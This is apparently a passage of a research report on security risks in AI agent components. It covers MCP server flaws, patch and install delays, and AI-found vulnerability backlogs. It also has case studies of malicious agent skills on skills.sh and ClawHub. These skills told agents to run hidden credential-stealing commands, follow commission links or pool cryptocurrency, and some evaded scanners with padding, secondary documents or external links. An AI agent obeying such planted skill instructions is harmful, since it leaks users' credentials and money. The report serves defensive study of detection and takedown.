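Remote servers are easier to follow, because anyone can test whether a server still responds and still has the flaw. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in nine days in July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. At the time of writing, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were under embargo, so the servers' users had no way of knowing about most of these flaws. Some developers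 released a fix within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned the code while their server kept running.

The 68 reports are a small part of what Padilla found. Of the 414 servers, 380 did not use OAuth, the usual standard for controlling who may connect. A server that lets strangers use its tools may never get an advisory, because its operator set it up that way. Without an advisory, it does not appear in any study of fix times.

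Between the scans of 21 and 24 July, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared. If each disappearance counted as a fix, the average flawed server would last less than six days at that rate, compared with the 64 days estimated above for an actual fix.

Most of these disappearances probably had nothing to do with security. Padilla attributes them to test deployments, restarts on free hosting services and developers' laptops going offline. Some servers may still have been running but counted as gone because they were slow to answer on 24 July. The scans confirmed 4% of the candidate addresses on 18 July, 12% on 21 July and 7% on 24 July, and the number of working servers is unlikely to have tripled in three days and then fallen by a third.

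Servers that Padilla rated critical were less likely to disappear, with 9 of 41 (22%) gone compared with 43% of the rest. Padilla at one point describes these nine as "remediated or decommissioned" but elsewhere gives the sounder reading, that disappearance alone cannot confirm a repair.

Whether a server's disappearance counts as remediation depends on whose exposure is considered. A permanent shutdown protects that server's users, at least from new attacks through it, but it doesn't fix the code, which the operator may start again at a new address and other people may also be running. A study should therefore record a repair only when the same server responds and the attack no longer works. It should treat a server that has stopped responding as a censored case, last seen on a known date. The usual assumption that censored cases resemble the others is still doubtful, because critical servers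 disappear less often. Calculating the result with every disappearance counted as an ending, and again with none, would at least show how much the choice matters.

### Installing the fix

Once a fix exists, users of a local server or a skill still have to install it, and there appear to be no published data on how quickly they do.

One reason is that such data are hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. MCP has no standard file for listing servers, whereas JavaScript projects list their packages in package.json, where a tool can check for outdated ones. Most of the applications kept their server list in a file, but only 31% of those used the most common file name, mcp.json, and 15% of all applications kept the list only in a database. An outsider who wants to count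 vulnerable installations first has to work out where each application stores its list.

Shared code adds another delay. He et al. describe a flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for building MCP servers and clients, which lacked a protection to stop malicious web pages from reaching servers on the user's own machine. Version 1.24.0 of the toolkit fixed this, but a server built with an older version stays vulnerable until its developer updates the toolkit and publishes a new release, and the user installs it. Developers also need correct advice about which versions are safe. For another flaw in the same toolkit, He et al. give version 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the one containing the fix.

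Figures for ordinary software give a rough idea of what to expect. Robinson and colleagues cite an industry finding that a fixed version was already available in 96% of downloads of vulnerable packages. The best evidence on updating in *SoK*, a review of AI-driven vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), comes from a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Half of them had the fix after 27 days if the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. In companies, a fix for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

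If local MCP servers followed the 27-day or 41-day pattern at a constant rate, users would take another 39 to 59 days on average to install the fix. With the 64 days needed to write it, that makes roughly 100 to 125 days from public disclosure to a repaired copy. This estimate is probably too low for servers that users set up once and forget, since these don't update automatically.

### AI-found flaws and the backlog of fixes

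AI models have made flaws much easier to find. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI. Few entries record how the flaw was found, so they can't be used to confirm this. Lbath and colleagues found that only 2 to 3% of entries name an AI system, and they treat that figure as a minimum.

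VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of vulnerabilities, or about 1,400 of the first 100,000. Since the total has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too. Google's threat researchers use a much narrower count but also see a rise, from 127 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026). The share exploited for 2026 may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest vulnerabilities.

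This surge shortens exposure windows but can make them look longer in the records. Lbath and colleagues found that, in software where the age of the code is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Each report ends a flaw's exposure sooner than it would otherwise have ended, but it also adds a very long completed case to the data. Anyone who compares the average age of newly disclosed flaws in 2025 and 2026 could therefore wrongly conclude that discovery is getting slower.

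Fixing has not sped up to match. In a sample of 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to software companies, Lbath and colleagues found a median of 96 to 119 days from report to fix in every year since 2016. These medians include only flaws that somebody fixed, so they would not show a growing pile of unfixed ones. The share of reports that lead to a fix is more informative, and it varies widely between programmes:

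| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing within projects' own workflow (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep, selected AI findings from Google | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
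| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot predate AI-driven discovery, and maintainers left many of their bulk reports unfixed well before 2026. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports.

Anthropic's reports come largely from Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises the results. It counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed, only 15 of them since September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a further 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

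Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so dividing 217 by 37,966 would be unfair to them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidates at over 29,000, of which staff had been able to check about 6,000. By VulnCheck's count, 4% of the reported flaws have been fixed. By the figures in the table, 12% have (629 of 5,087). The gap may exist because VulnCheck relied on the status of individual entries, whereas Anthropic also has a total for flaws "patched upstream", which includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two and concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading, and that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

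On either count, reports are arriving faster than fixes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave June totals of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, which left about 1,500 open. By November, using the higher count of fixes, about 4,460 were open. Maintainers fixed roughly 110 a month in between. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than three years even if no new reports arrived. Not every report in the backlog describes a real vulnerability, though. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

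These counts cover open-source software in general and don't separate out agent components. MCP servers seem likely to have the same problem, but worse. Padilla, working alone, produced about one advisory per working day for ten weeks, and most of the recipients were individual developers with no process for handling security reports. Faster discovery would then shorten the time flaws go unnoticed but leave more of them known and unfixed.

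The wait after disclosure matters because attackers can be quick. Lbath and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE entry. In every year since 2022, the median time between entry and listing was 2 to 5 days. Few flaws reach that list, but for most of those that do, a fix that took 64 days would come too late. Releasing a fix also shows attackers what was wrong, and AI models have built working attacks from public fixes within hours. In the records up to October 2026, this had not yet shortened the time from disclosure to attack.

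## How long malicious components last

In July 2026, one attacker published credential-stealing code through two kinds of registry. Researchers found one malicious package on PyPI in under two hours and another in under an hour. Related skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, carried malicious instructions for three weeks before anyone noticed.

### One attacker on two registries

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to the GitHub account karli-paperclip, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The malware checked more than 100 file locations where developers keep passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker's server.

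| Date (UTC) | skills.sh and GitHub | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike domain and copies Paperclip's source code | |
| 5 July | The copied skills show their first installs; their files are still clean | |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the surrounding repository, but not to the skills | |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places; the skills reach number 8 on the trending list | |
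| 13 July | Repositories imitating Browser Use appear | browser-use-headless appears; discovery takes under two hours |
| 20 July | | paperclip-ai appears; discovery takes under an hour |
| 26 July | | Last recorded downloads of both packages |
| 30 July | The attacker adds code that runs whenever someone installs the copied Paperclip | |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills, late in the day | |
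| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of the report | |

The skills had been malicious for 21 days when Zenity Labs noticed them. That is roughly 250 times as long as the first PyPI package went unnoticed, and 500 times as long as the second. Anyone who ran the copied Paperclip program itself could have been exposed from 6 July, five days before the skills became malicious.

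The two PyPI figures measure time to discovery, not removal. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), the public entry for browser-use-headless, appeared at 19:50 on the day of the upload, so public disclosure took less than 20 hours. But people or programs kept downloading both packages until 26 July, 13 days after the first discovery and 6 days after the second. Many of these downloads may have been automated, but automated downloads also require the files to be available. If PyPI still offered the files until then, it took far longer to remove them than Vercel took to remove the skills.

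Quick discovery did not prevent harm. According to the entry for paperclip-ai, as reproduced by the security vendor Hacktron, the attacker quickly tested whether the stolen credentials worked.

By 2 August the install counters for the Paperclip skills together exceeded 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this total does not count unique users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six listed skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several skills later had about 300,000 each. These similar counts suggest that people or programs usually installed the whole set at once, in which case 1.7 million represents about 280,000 installations of the set. One user or build server may have installed it many times.

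The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless. Even after that date, installing a skill did not run the malware unless the agent also followed the setup guide or ran the software it recommended. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be far below 280,000.

The installs from the six clean days still helped the attacker, because they made the skills look popular and stayed on the skills' record after the contents changed. The attacker may also have inflated the counters, as Li and colleagues report happened in an earlier campaign on ClawHub, but there is no direct evidence of that here.

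### Why the skills lasted longer

PyPI probably has more people and programs checking new uploads. The automated scanner Amazon Inspector and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first package, and Mańkowski also reported the second. Zenity Labs found the skills while running a large batch through its analysis system before a conference talk, so the discovery date depended partly on when the conference was held. The skills were on the trending list throughout July, but nobody who installed them seems to have reported a problem.

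After 13 July, a search was enough to find the skills, without any new detection method. The package discovered that day sent stolen data to the server that the skills' setup guide fetched its code from. One of the Browser Use look-alike skills included instructions for agents to install that package by name, and it stayed online after OSV had listed the package as malicious. A week later, paperclip-ai arrived on PyPI from the same GitHub organisation that hosted the malicious skills. A search of skills.sh for the server, the package or the organisation could have exposed the campaign, but 19 days went by.

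A different explanation is that skills are harder to scan than packages. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the written instructions and only 8.5% in scripts. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. In their hand-labelled sample, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that reviewers thought deserved attention. In a test reported in *From Instructions to Exploits*, one scanner found 94% of malicious skills when it used one language model and 62% when it used another.

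But this explanation fits the Paperclip skills poorly. Their setup guide contained an ordinary command that downloaded an encoded file, decoded it, ran it and deleted it. The command also turned off the check that the server was genuine. A simple text search of the right file could have found the command.

The location of the command may have mattered more. Each skill's main file described legitimate work, and the malicious command was in a second document that agents were to open only if they needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills referred the agent to the skill that used this document, so they could lead to the malware without containing it. A scanner that read only the main files would have missed the command, and so would a test run that never required installation. By contrast, the stealer in browser-use-headless ran as soon as a program imported the infected file.

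The skills were clean copies of real ones when they first appeared on skills.sh, so checking them then would not have exposed the attack. The attacker later changed the files in the GitHub repository, and the skills kept their names and install counts.

The two registries differed in all these conditions at once, so one campaign cannot show how much each contributed. For 19 days, a search would have been enough to find the campaign, which suggests that the main problem was too few people looking. The hidden location and the clean start would matter more on a registry with regular checks.

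The dates for skills.sh come mostly from Zenity Labs, although an Internet Archive copy confirms that the skills were trending on 11 July. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents and used the research to promote a scanning tool.

### The 157 malicious skills of January 2026

Liu and colleagues searched two whole registries instead of following one attacker. Their programs first looked for suspicious patterns in the text and code of every skill. The programs then ran the flagged skills in isolated containers, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what each one did. Two researchers reviewed every skill that behaved suspiciously.

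| Step | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Copy of skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 |
| Suspicious patterns in text or code | 4,287 |
| Suspicious behaviour in a test run of up to 60 seconds | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by both reviewers | 157 |

One actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. Once somebody had recognised one of them, a search for the shared lines would have found the rest.

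Liu and colleagues write that the skills went undetected for three months, but they give no dates for individual skills. Three months is roughly the time between the launch of Anthropic's skill format in October 2025 and the January copy, so it is the longest any of these skills could have been available by then. If malicious skills had arrived at a steady rate, their average age on the day of the copy would have been about six weeks. It was probably lower, because the number of malicious skills grew faster towards the end of the period. Each skill remained available after the copy until someone removed it.

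All 157 skills eventually disappeared from the registries after the researchers reported them, 147 of them by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Without dates for the reports and removals, nobody can calculate how long the removals took. Some of the skills may still exist elsewhere, because both registries mainly index skills that other people host on GitHub, and deleting a listing doesn't delete those files.

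The search may have missed many malicious skills. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspects that they had not confirmed, and concluded that 93.2% contained triggers that the test run had not set off, such as a check for a particular type of computer. In an appendix, they call these skills dormant malware. If that is right, the two registries contained about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 for every one that the researchers confirmed. This seems too high, because a conditional trigger is not malicious in itself, and most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious by manual review were legitimate tools, such as password managers. The researchers put the share of clear misses at 1.9%, or about 78 skills.

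### The ClawHub campaign

The early 2026 campaign on ClawHub is a useful comparison with the one on skills.sh because its attackers hid very little. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), the first known upload was a supposed trading bot on 27 January. The attackers had published 28 malicious skills by 29 January, and a much larger wave followed between 31 January and 2 February.

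Most of the skills listed an extra program as a requirement for the user or the agent to install. The program then stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%). In many cases the harmful command was in plain text in the first paragraph, and OpenSourceMalware's team found its first example within minutes. The team saw no sign that anyone was scanning the registry. Such skills went unnoticed, if only for a few days, even though their harmful commands were easy to find and read.

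On 1 February, five days after the first known upload, Koi disclosed 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. It had checked all 2,857 skills then in the registry (12% were malicious), and 335 of the 341 belonged to the same campaign. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824, about 8% of a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Li and colleagues report that another security company, Antiy, had already counted 1,184 by 5 February, and they attribute all of them to twelve accounts.

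One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 skills in OpenSourceMalware's list. ClawHub had deleted the account by 3 February, when the team last updated its article, so the skills it published in the second wave stayed in the registry for about three days at most.

Other accounts lasted longer. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of ClawHub's command-line tool, called "clawhub", from a user named zaycv. Snyk found it on 2 February, when it had 7,743 downloads, and it disappeared from the registry the next day. (Snyk calls 2 February a Sunday, but it was a Monday, so the discovery date could be off by one day.) Later on 3 February, Snyk found that the attacker had returned with a renamed copy, "clawdhub1", which had nearly 100 installs and was still active when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

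The attacker could return so quickly because ClawHub had apparently removed the skill but not the account. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other skills from zaycv were still available on 5 February. Of the 76 malicious skills confirmed in the paper, 8 could still be installed that day. Three of those 8 were from the first wave, uploaded on 27, 28 and 29 January. They had been available for at least seven to nine days, and they are censored cases because they had not yet been removed. All three were also on Koi's list of 1 February, which Koi says it gave to ClawHub.

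The window is much longer when measured for the whole campaign than for a single listing. The window for the "clawhub" listing closed on 3 February, but within hours the same attacker was offering the same malware under a new name, so the threat to users had hardly changed. The server that delivered this malware was still supplying new skills in May, more than three months after the first public reports.

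Copies also remained in the project's public GitHub repository. OpenSourceMalware contacted the maintainers several times and concluded from their reply that they did not intend to remove these copies. Similarly, *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious modules for the Go programming language often stay available through a download proxy long after their source has disappeared from GitHub.

Leftover copies of deleted skills can distort later measurements. *From Instructions to Exploits* attributes 354 malicious skills in its April copy of ClawHub to hightower6eu, the same number that OpenSourceMalware had listed in February. If ClawHub deleted that account by 3 February, the April copy must have included files from skills that were no longer in the registry. An investigator who knew only that the skills were gone by the follow-up check on 15 July could then conclude that they had been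 available for up to 165 days, when the true figure was about three.

The number of survivors in that follow-up also overstates the remaining danger to new users. Of the 23 malicious skills still identifiable in July, the registry had already labelled 19 as malicious and 4 as suspicious. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills its scanners flag as malicious, so new users could probably still download at most a few of the 23.

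### Skills that passed the scanners

ClawHub introduced this screening after the February reports. It uses the ClawScan scanner and VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Between February and May 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat research team still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for investors. They used the same kind of fake requirement as the February campaign, with a new server and a new password-stealing program. One had passed ClawHub's automated checks, and the other had no verdict. Both dated from 17 May, so they may have been only days old when Unit 42 found them.

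A third skill, omnicogg, had been available for much longer. It contained the February malware followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) exposed it on 6 March, 19 days after its upload. Unit 42 found that users could still download it in mid-May, about 89 days after its upload and 70 days after Cohen's article.

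The last two skills made money without conventional malware, which is what virus scanners look for. Money-radar offered financial advice and told the agent to always use links that earned its author a commission. The author could change the recommended products at any time by editing a file on an outside website. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before outsiders drove up the price.

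Attackers can also keep the harmful part outside the files that a scanner checks. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* lists 40 skills that sent users to the same malicious website for a supposed requirement, with only the link in the skills themselves.

Once a registry has scanners, how attackers write and package a skill affects how long it lasts. The five cases don't show how often this happens, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many the scanners blocked.

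Automatically removing every suspicious skill would also have drawbacks. *From Instructions to Exploits* scanned all 66,157 skills in its copy of ClawHub and flagged 2,473, of which manual review confirmed 627. A registry that acted on the scan alone would have removed about three unconfirmed skills for every confirmed one.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. A public article had not led to omnicogg's removal in ten weeks, but the direct report apparently did. Registry operators may not see every article about the components they host, so researchers should report malicious components to them directly, even when they also publish their findings. Unit 42 gives no dates for its reports or the removals.

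### Detection time and takedown time

Package registries and browser extension stores had similar problems long before agent skills existed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 4,669 malicious PyPI packages, which found that about 75% had reached users' projects and more than 72% were still on mirror servers after they were discovered. They also cite a 2024 study of the Chrome Web Store, which found that half of the extensions with known vulnerabilities remained unfixed two years after disclosure. Those vulnerabilities were unintended, and a store may be slower to act on them than on malware. Both studies show that discovery did not reliably end the exposure on older platforms, but neither provides a baseline for how quickly a registry finds malicious skills.

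The recent cases give a rough comparison of the time to discovery and the time to removal.

| Component | From malicious upload or change to discovery | From report or public disclosure to removal |
|---|---|---|
| browser-use-headless, PyPI | Under 2 hours | Unknown; downloads continued for 13 days |
| paperclip-ai, PyPI | Under 1 hour | Unknown; downloads continued for 6 days |
| Paperclip skills, skills.sh | 21 days | Under 12 hours |
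| "clawhub" skill, ClawHub | Unknown | About 1 day |
| Three first-wave skills, ClawHub | At most 3 to 5 days | At least 4 days |
| omnicogg, ClawHub | At most 19 days | At least 10 weeks |

Discovery took from less than an hour to three weeks, a range of about 500 to one. The Paperclip skills were gone within 12 hours of a report, but the three first-wave skills were still available four days after Koi's disclosure. Removal times after a report therefore differed by a factor of at least eight, and possibly much more, because nobody knows when those three skills were removed. Discovery time seems to vary more than removal time after a report, but this is based on only a handful of cases, and the gap would narrow if the three skills were removed very late. Postmark-mcp can't be included in this comparison because its discovery date is missing.

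For the Paperclip skills, detection took about 21 of the 22 days. An instant response from Vercel would have saved half a day at most, whereas a search on 13 July could have saved almost three weeks. For Omnicogg, the longer delay came after discovery, which took at most 19 days. If ClawHub had acted on the public article, the skill would have left the registry at least 70 days sooner.

These are only the components that someone detected, and including undetected ones would widen the range of detection times further. Slow removals are probably under-represented too, because researchers often withhold details of a malicious component while people can still install it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues left some of their confirmed cases out of the published list for this reason.

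## How often to check installed components

Users can check the components installed on their own machines, though they cannot make a registry find malicious ones sooner. How soon they find a problem depends on how often they check, but usually more on what the check can detect.

### The expected delay

Suppose an owner checks every T days and a component turns bad at a random moment between two checks. The next check comes T/2 days later on average. If each check catches the problem with probability p, independently of earlier checks, finding it takes 1/p checks on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each further one adds T days, so the expected delay is

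T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T = T(1/p − 1/2).

| Checks | Delay if p = 0.4 | Delay if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 14 days | 5.25 days |
| Daily | 2 days | 0.75 days |

Switching from weekly to daily checks cuts the delay to a seventh, while doubling the detection probability cuts the delay under weekly checks by less than two thirds. By this formula, a mediocre scanner that runs every day finds problems sooner than a good one that runs every week. The formula also implies that every problem is eventually found. At p = 0.4, only 13% of problems would remain undetected after four checks, and under 2% after eight.

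All of this assumes that the checks are independent, which they rarely are. A scanner with fixed rules returns the same result every time it reads the same files. If it catches 40% of malicious components in a test, it will probably keep catching that kind and keep missing the other 60%, so running it more often helps very little. The table below shows how long the average malicious component would go unnoticed in its first 90 days. The last row adds a different kind of check, run monthly, which detects half of what the scanner cannot.

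| Checks | Calculation | Average days unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, weekly | 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 90 | 55.4 |
| Scanner, daily | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 90 | 54.2 |
| Scanner weekly, different check monthly | 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.3 × 90 | 32.9 |

Seven times as many scans save about one day, and one different check a month saves more than 22.

Real scanners fall between the two extremes, and how much their misses overlap depends on the pair. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. GuardDog, which follows written rules, missed 10.1% of the malicious ones. IntelGuard, which has a language model compare code with known malware, missed 6.2%. If their misses were independent, only 0.6% would escape both, but 2.6% did. Even a weak tool can be useful when combined with another.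 SocketAI caught only 44% by itself, yet only 4.9% of the malicious versions escaped both it and GuardDog, slightly fewer than independence would predict. Two versions of a tool called SAP examined the same features and missed almost the same packages, so combining them gained nothing.

Attackers can also design components to pass the checks they expect, as some skills on ClawHub apparently did.

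### Checks at installation and at every change

A check before installation can prevent harm altogether, because nothing has run yet. It covers the files as delivered and takes a minute or two of computing, plus a person's time if it raises an alert. However, the result applies only to that version.

Some components change much more often than others. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared all published versions of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. About 21% had changed their description, packages or web address, and at least half of those first did so on the day they appeared. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three quarters of the entries did not change in that time. Many skills also rarely change. In a sample of ClawHub skills for software engineering, *Inside the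 Skill Market* (2026) found that most had only one version, while 12 had more than 20. An installation check may therefore stay valid for months, but the owner needs a way to know when it is no longer valid.

The usual way to detect changes is to compare fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code. The owner stores the fingerprints of all the component's files at approval and recalculates them before each use. If any fingerprint differs, the component has to pass a new check. The comparison takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in checking whatever has changed.

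For an MCP server, the fingerprint should also cover the tool names, descriptions and parameters that the server sends to the agent. These cannot be checked against the registry, where Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records. *MCP-38* (2026), a March catalogue of MCP threats, found that client applications did not alert users to changed definitions either. Most such changes will be harmless. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of servers' original tools by the latest version.

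The comparison has to treat text exactly the same way each time. When Bharti first compared an MCP scanner's stored fingerprints with the registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false because one program had stripped blank spaces and the other had not.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the fingerprinted content is the same. It does not cover instructions that a skill fetches from a website, or the code behind a remote server's tools. The server's address can also change. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host at first use and warn the user if it changes.

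Owners can close part of this gap by saving a copy of any outside instructions and having the agent use the copy. For remote tools, they can repeat a fixed set of requests and compare the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this with 16 servers. By day 22, seven tools were giving different answers, although none of the servers had changed the version number it reported. In a simulated attack, the method cut the share of calls that returned wrong data from 6.3% to 1.7%. It works better for tools whose answers should stay the same, such as unit converters, than for tools such as news searches.

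### Scheduled checks, advisories and run-time monitoring

A scheduled check covers every component, including those that appear unchanged. One reason to do this is that a component's surroundings, such as the ownership of its repository, can change while its files stay the same. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories, with 121 skills between them, that a stranger could have taken over. The skills' files would have looked the same until the takeover, but periodically checking who owns each repository could give a warning.

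The other reason to re-scan installed components is that scanners improve, while a scanner that isn't updated gets worse at catching new malware. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, trained several detectors on malicious Python packages from 2021 and 2022. One caught 80% of the malicious packages from those years but only 53% of those from 2024. The best time to re-scan everything is just after a scanner update, because scanning the same files with the same rules will mostly miss the same problems.

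Re-checking only the components that change most often saves effort but can miss most changes. In Bharti's data, re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have covered only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new arrivals. Checking every component takes more computing but is easy to plan. For 1,000 components, a weekly round means 143 checks a day. The scanner must also read current data. Bharti found that 747 of 18,543 stored verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

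Checking installed components against each new advisory takes much less work, because other people have already investigated the problem and a program can compare the affected versions with a list of what is installed. Mistakes in matching versions can still cause false alarms. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that one scanner often dropped or simplified the version number when it queried a vulnerability database, so it reported flaws that did not apply.

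An advisory check finds only problems that someone has already reported. The OSV entry for postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the malicious release, so an owner who relied on that database would not have learned of the problem sooner, even with hourly checks. Many problems never get an advisory, including most cases where a server lets strangers use its tools.

Run-time monitoring records what a component does, such as the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. It can catch fetched instructions and delayed actions that inspecting the files would not reveal. Liu and colleagues concluded that detecting the malicious skills they had clearly missed would require monitoring over several sessions, because these skills stored something in one session and ran it in a later one.

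Monitoring uses computing power continuously, and its logs may contain private data. It also has to be fast to block anything. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, assume that a monitor has less than a second to decide whether an agent may load a skill, while the detectors with language models that Yang and colleagues tested took 20 to 271 seconds. If a monitor only raises an alert, some harm may already have happened. A monitor may also record the wrong things. The blind copies from postmark-mcp went through the same email service as the genuine messages, so a list of contacted network addresses would have looked normal. If a tool runs on a remote server, the user can monitor only what the agent sends and receives.

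### What detectors catch

A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious components it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Most detectors calculate a score for each component and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by the user. A lower threshold raises both rates.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested one detector in two settings for 37 days. The first was PyPI, which received 91,949 packages, including 216 known malicious ones. The second was a large software company that used 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases in that time.

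| Threshold, by nominal false-alarm rate | Malicious packages found on PyPI | False alarms a day, PyPI | False alarms a day, company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 | 1.24 |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 743 | 3.5 |

PyPI's maintainers said in interviews that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts, at about a minute each. They had already ended an earlier scanning trial because of false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, which the researchers chose for PyPI, the detector found 2.5 malicious packages and raised 2.2 false alarms a day. Montaruli and colleagues calculate that the false alarms would take 15 minutes a week, which is within the 20 minutes available. But maintainers also have to read the true alerts, which would bring the total to about 33 minutes a week.

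The company could use a far more sensitive setting because it had far fewer releases to check. Only 2.9% of its releases caused a false alarm at the 10% threshold, probably because established packages look less suspicious than the average new upload. The 91% detection rate comes from PyPI. The rate in the company is unknown because no attack on these packages took place during the trial.

Results from test collections can look much better than this. In the npm comparison, 97% of GuardDog's alerts were correct, but nearly half of the packages were malicious. GuardDog also flagged about 2.5% of the harmless packages. If only 0.23% of packages were malicious, as in the PyPI trial, about 8% of its alerts would be correct. For IntelGuard, the figure would fall from 98% to about 13%. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the test's harmless packages were popular, and popular packages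 tend to cause more false alarms.

Skills are harder to judge, because legitimate skills, like malicious ones, give the agent instructions, install software and use passwords. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector and language model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time per skill | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
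| ClawHub's own rules, no model | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 s | None |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, no model | 36.1% | 12.0% | 4 s | None |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69 s | $0.0004 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 110 s | $0.55 |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 s | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 70 s | $0.51 |

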